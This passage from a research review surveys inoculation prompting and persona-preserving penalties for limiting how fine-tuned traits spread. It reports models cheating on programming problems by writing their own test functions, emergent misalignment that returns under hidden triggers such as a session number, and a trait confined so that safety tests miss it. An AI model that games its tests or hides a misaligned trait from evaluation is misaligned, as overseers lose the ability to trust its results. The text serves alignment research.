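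Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. They also found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, while a prompt that described coding without mentioning any fault didn't help.

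A separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), inoculated models against cheating on coding tests, sycophancy, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that brought out the trait more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untuned model ignored every instruction to cheat, so its responses gave no basis for ranking the prompts.

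Inoculation requires developers to know about the trait in advance, and small changes in the prompt's wording can affect how well it works. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

### How the trait returns

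Inoculation often ties a trait to certain prompts without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant", although the original model didn't.

Other ways of limiting the spread left similar triggers. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate for that mixture was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 trained on the control data, in which users request insecure code for teaching, seemed aligned in ordinary conversations but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned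 preparing material for a class.

A prompt's hidden state helps predict whether the prompt will bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models against misalignment from bad advice and against writing in capitals. The inoculated 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers also compared the hidden states of many prompts with the average hidden state from training.

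| Trait and model | Correlation with hidden-state similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This gives some support to the simpler account, in which a trait appears wherever the network's state resembles its state in training. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, which somewhat favours hidden states, but the gap for capitals is probably too large for that choice to explain. They didn't change the hidden states directly, so the evidence is correlational.

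Developers have tried to make the trigger harder to reach. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the trait with a newly learned token. After ordinary inoculation, typing the description brought misalignment back in 12% to 32% of answers, compared with at most 8% with the learned token. One of the three model families also lost part of the trait the developers wanted to keep. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that mentioned a quarantine, sandbox or simulation all raised misalignment even with a learned token.

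Replacing the inoculation prompt with a neutral one on some examples can also help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), this preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced leakage of the unwanted one on average across six set-ups, though leakage rose in one.

An adapter can replace the prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to show the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned the task. They then removed the first adapter. This method worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, including hate speech that the model refused to write, and it left fewer and weaker triggers. But the simplest version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

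### Protecting the default persona

Another remedy is to train under one prompt while penalising changes under another. Persona-preserving regularisation, the method proposed in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, does this for the default persona. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0)\big),$$

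where $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far their output probabilities differ. The penalty applies only with no system prompt. Even so, when the team trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, it cut the average rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

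The team also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could cheat by supplying its own test function. They trained the model under a prompt describing an expert programmer and measured its accuracy and cheating on 150 new problems. For inoculation, they used a training prompt that explained and encouraged the cheat.

| Training | Cheating, programmer prompt (%) | Cheating, no system prompt (%) | Accuracy, programmer prompt (%) | Accuracy, no system prompt (%) |
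|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 43.3 |
| Penalty under the training prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7 | 23.3 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 0.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Across four test prompts, ordinary GRPO produced cheating rates of 42% to 55%, and adding a penalty to protect the default persona reduced them to at most 0.2%. The new penalty also kept most of the accuracy gained under the programmer prompt, while the usual penalty lost more than half. Cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the new penalty didn't apply. The team suggests that the penalty made cheating too rare during training for the reward to reinforce it.

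Inoculation did badly here, perhaps because its prompt explained the cheat, which encouraged the model to practise it. It worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, where it cut the misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75–90%. But preventing a model from generalising from its hacks is a different goal from preventing the hacks.

Protecting the default persona in supervised fine-tuning can also make a bad trait harder to find, because it confines the trait without removing it. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a specific session number in the system prompt. Without the penalty that protects the default persona, the model gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with the number and 49% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 69% and 3%, so a safety test that didn't use the number would miss most of the problem.

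The penalty can also block changes that developers want to spread. Riché and colleagues tested a similar penalty in nine set-ups where one trait was supposed to spread and another wasn't, and it did worst overall of the four existing methods they compared. In the programming experiment, accuracy with no system prompt rose 1.8 points after training, a gain of fewer than three problems. Accuracy was lower with larger penalties.

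A developer could penalise changes to the solver's outputs while training the verifier. Marek and colleagues tested a similar remedy for forgetting. The penalty could keep the verifier's harshness from spreading to the solver, but it could also block the improvement in solving that verifier training sometimes brings.

### Would a verifier's habits spread?

None of the 15 training prompts in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes a verifier. The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' finding, from their work on the assistant axis, that evaluators, examiners and reviewers are among the characters most like the default assistant. If a verifier's prompt is also close to the default, habits trained under it should spread widely, perhaps more widely than habits trained under a playful persona.

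But the axis measures only one direction, so a verifier could resemble the default along it and still differ in others. For instance, its prompt may require a one-word verdict. A verifier also reads a proposed answer along with the question, whereas the persona experiments changed only the system prompt. The researchers leave open whether their result extends to contexts that come from the conversation itself. Earlier evidence that misalignment spreads less when the task changes suggests that these differences could limit how far a verifier's habits spread.

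Another reason for caution is that the evidence for the hierarchy comes from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with small adapters on mostly artificial behaviours. The goblin habit in OpenAI's model came from reinforcement learning in a much larger model, and nobody has published a measurement of the distance between that model's Nerdy persona and its default one.

Developers could measure these distances for their own roles before training by averaging a model's hidden states under its planner, solver and verifier prompts, first on the same texts and then on each role's normal inputs. If the verifier were close to the solver on the same texts but far from it on normal inputs, the two measurements would predict different amounts of spread. The weather-metaphor test described earlier would show which prediction was better.
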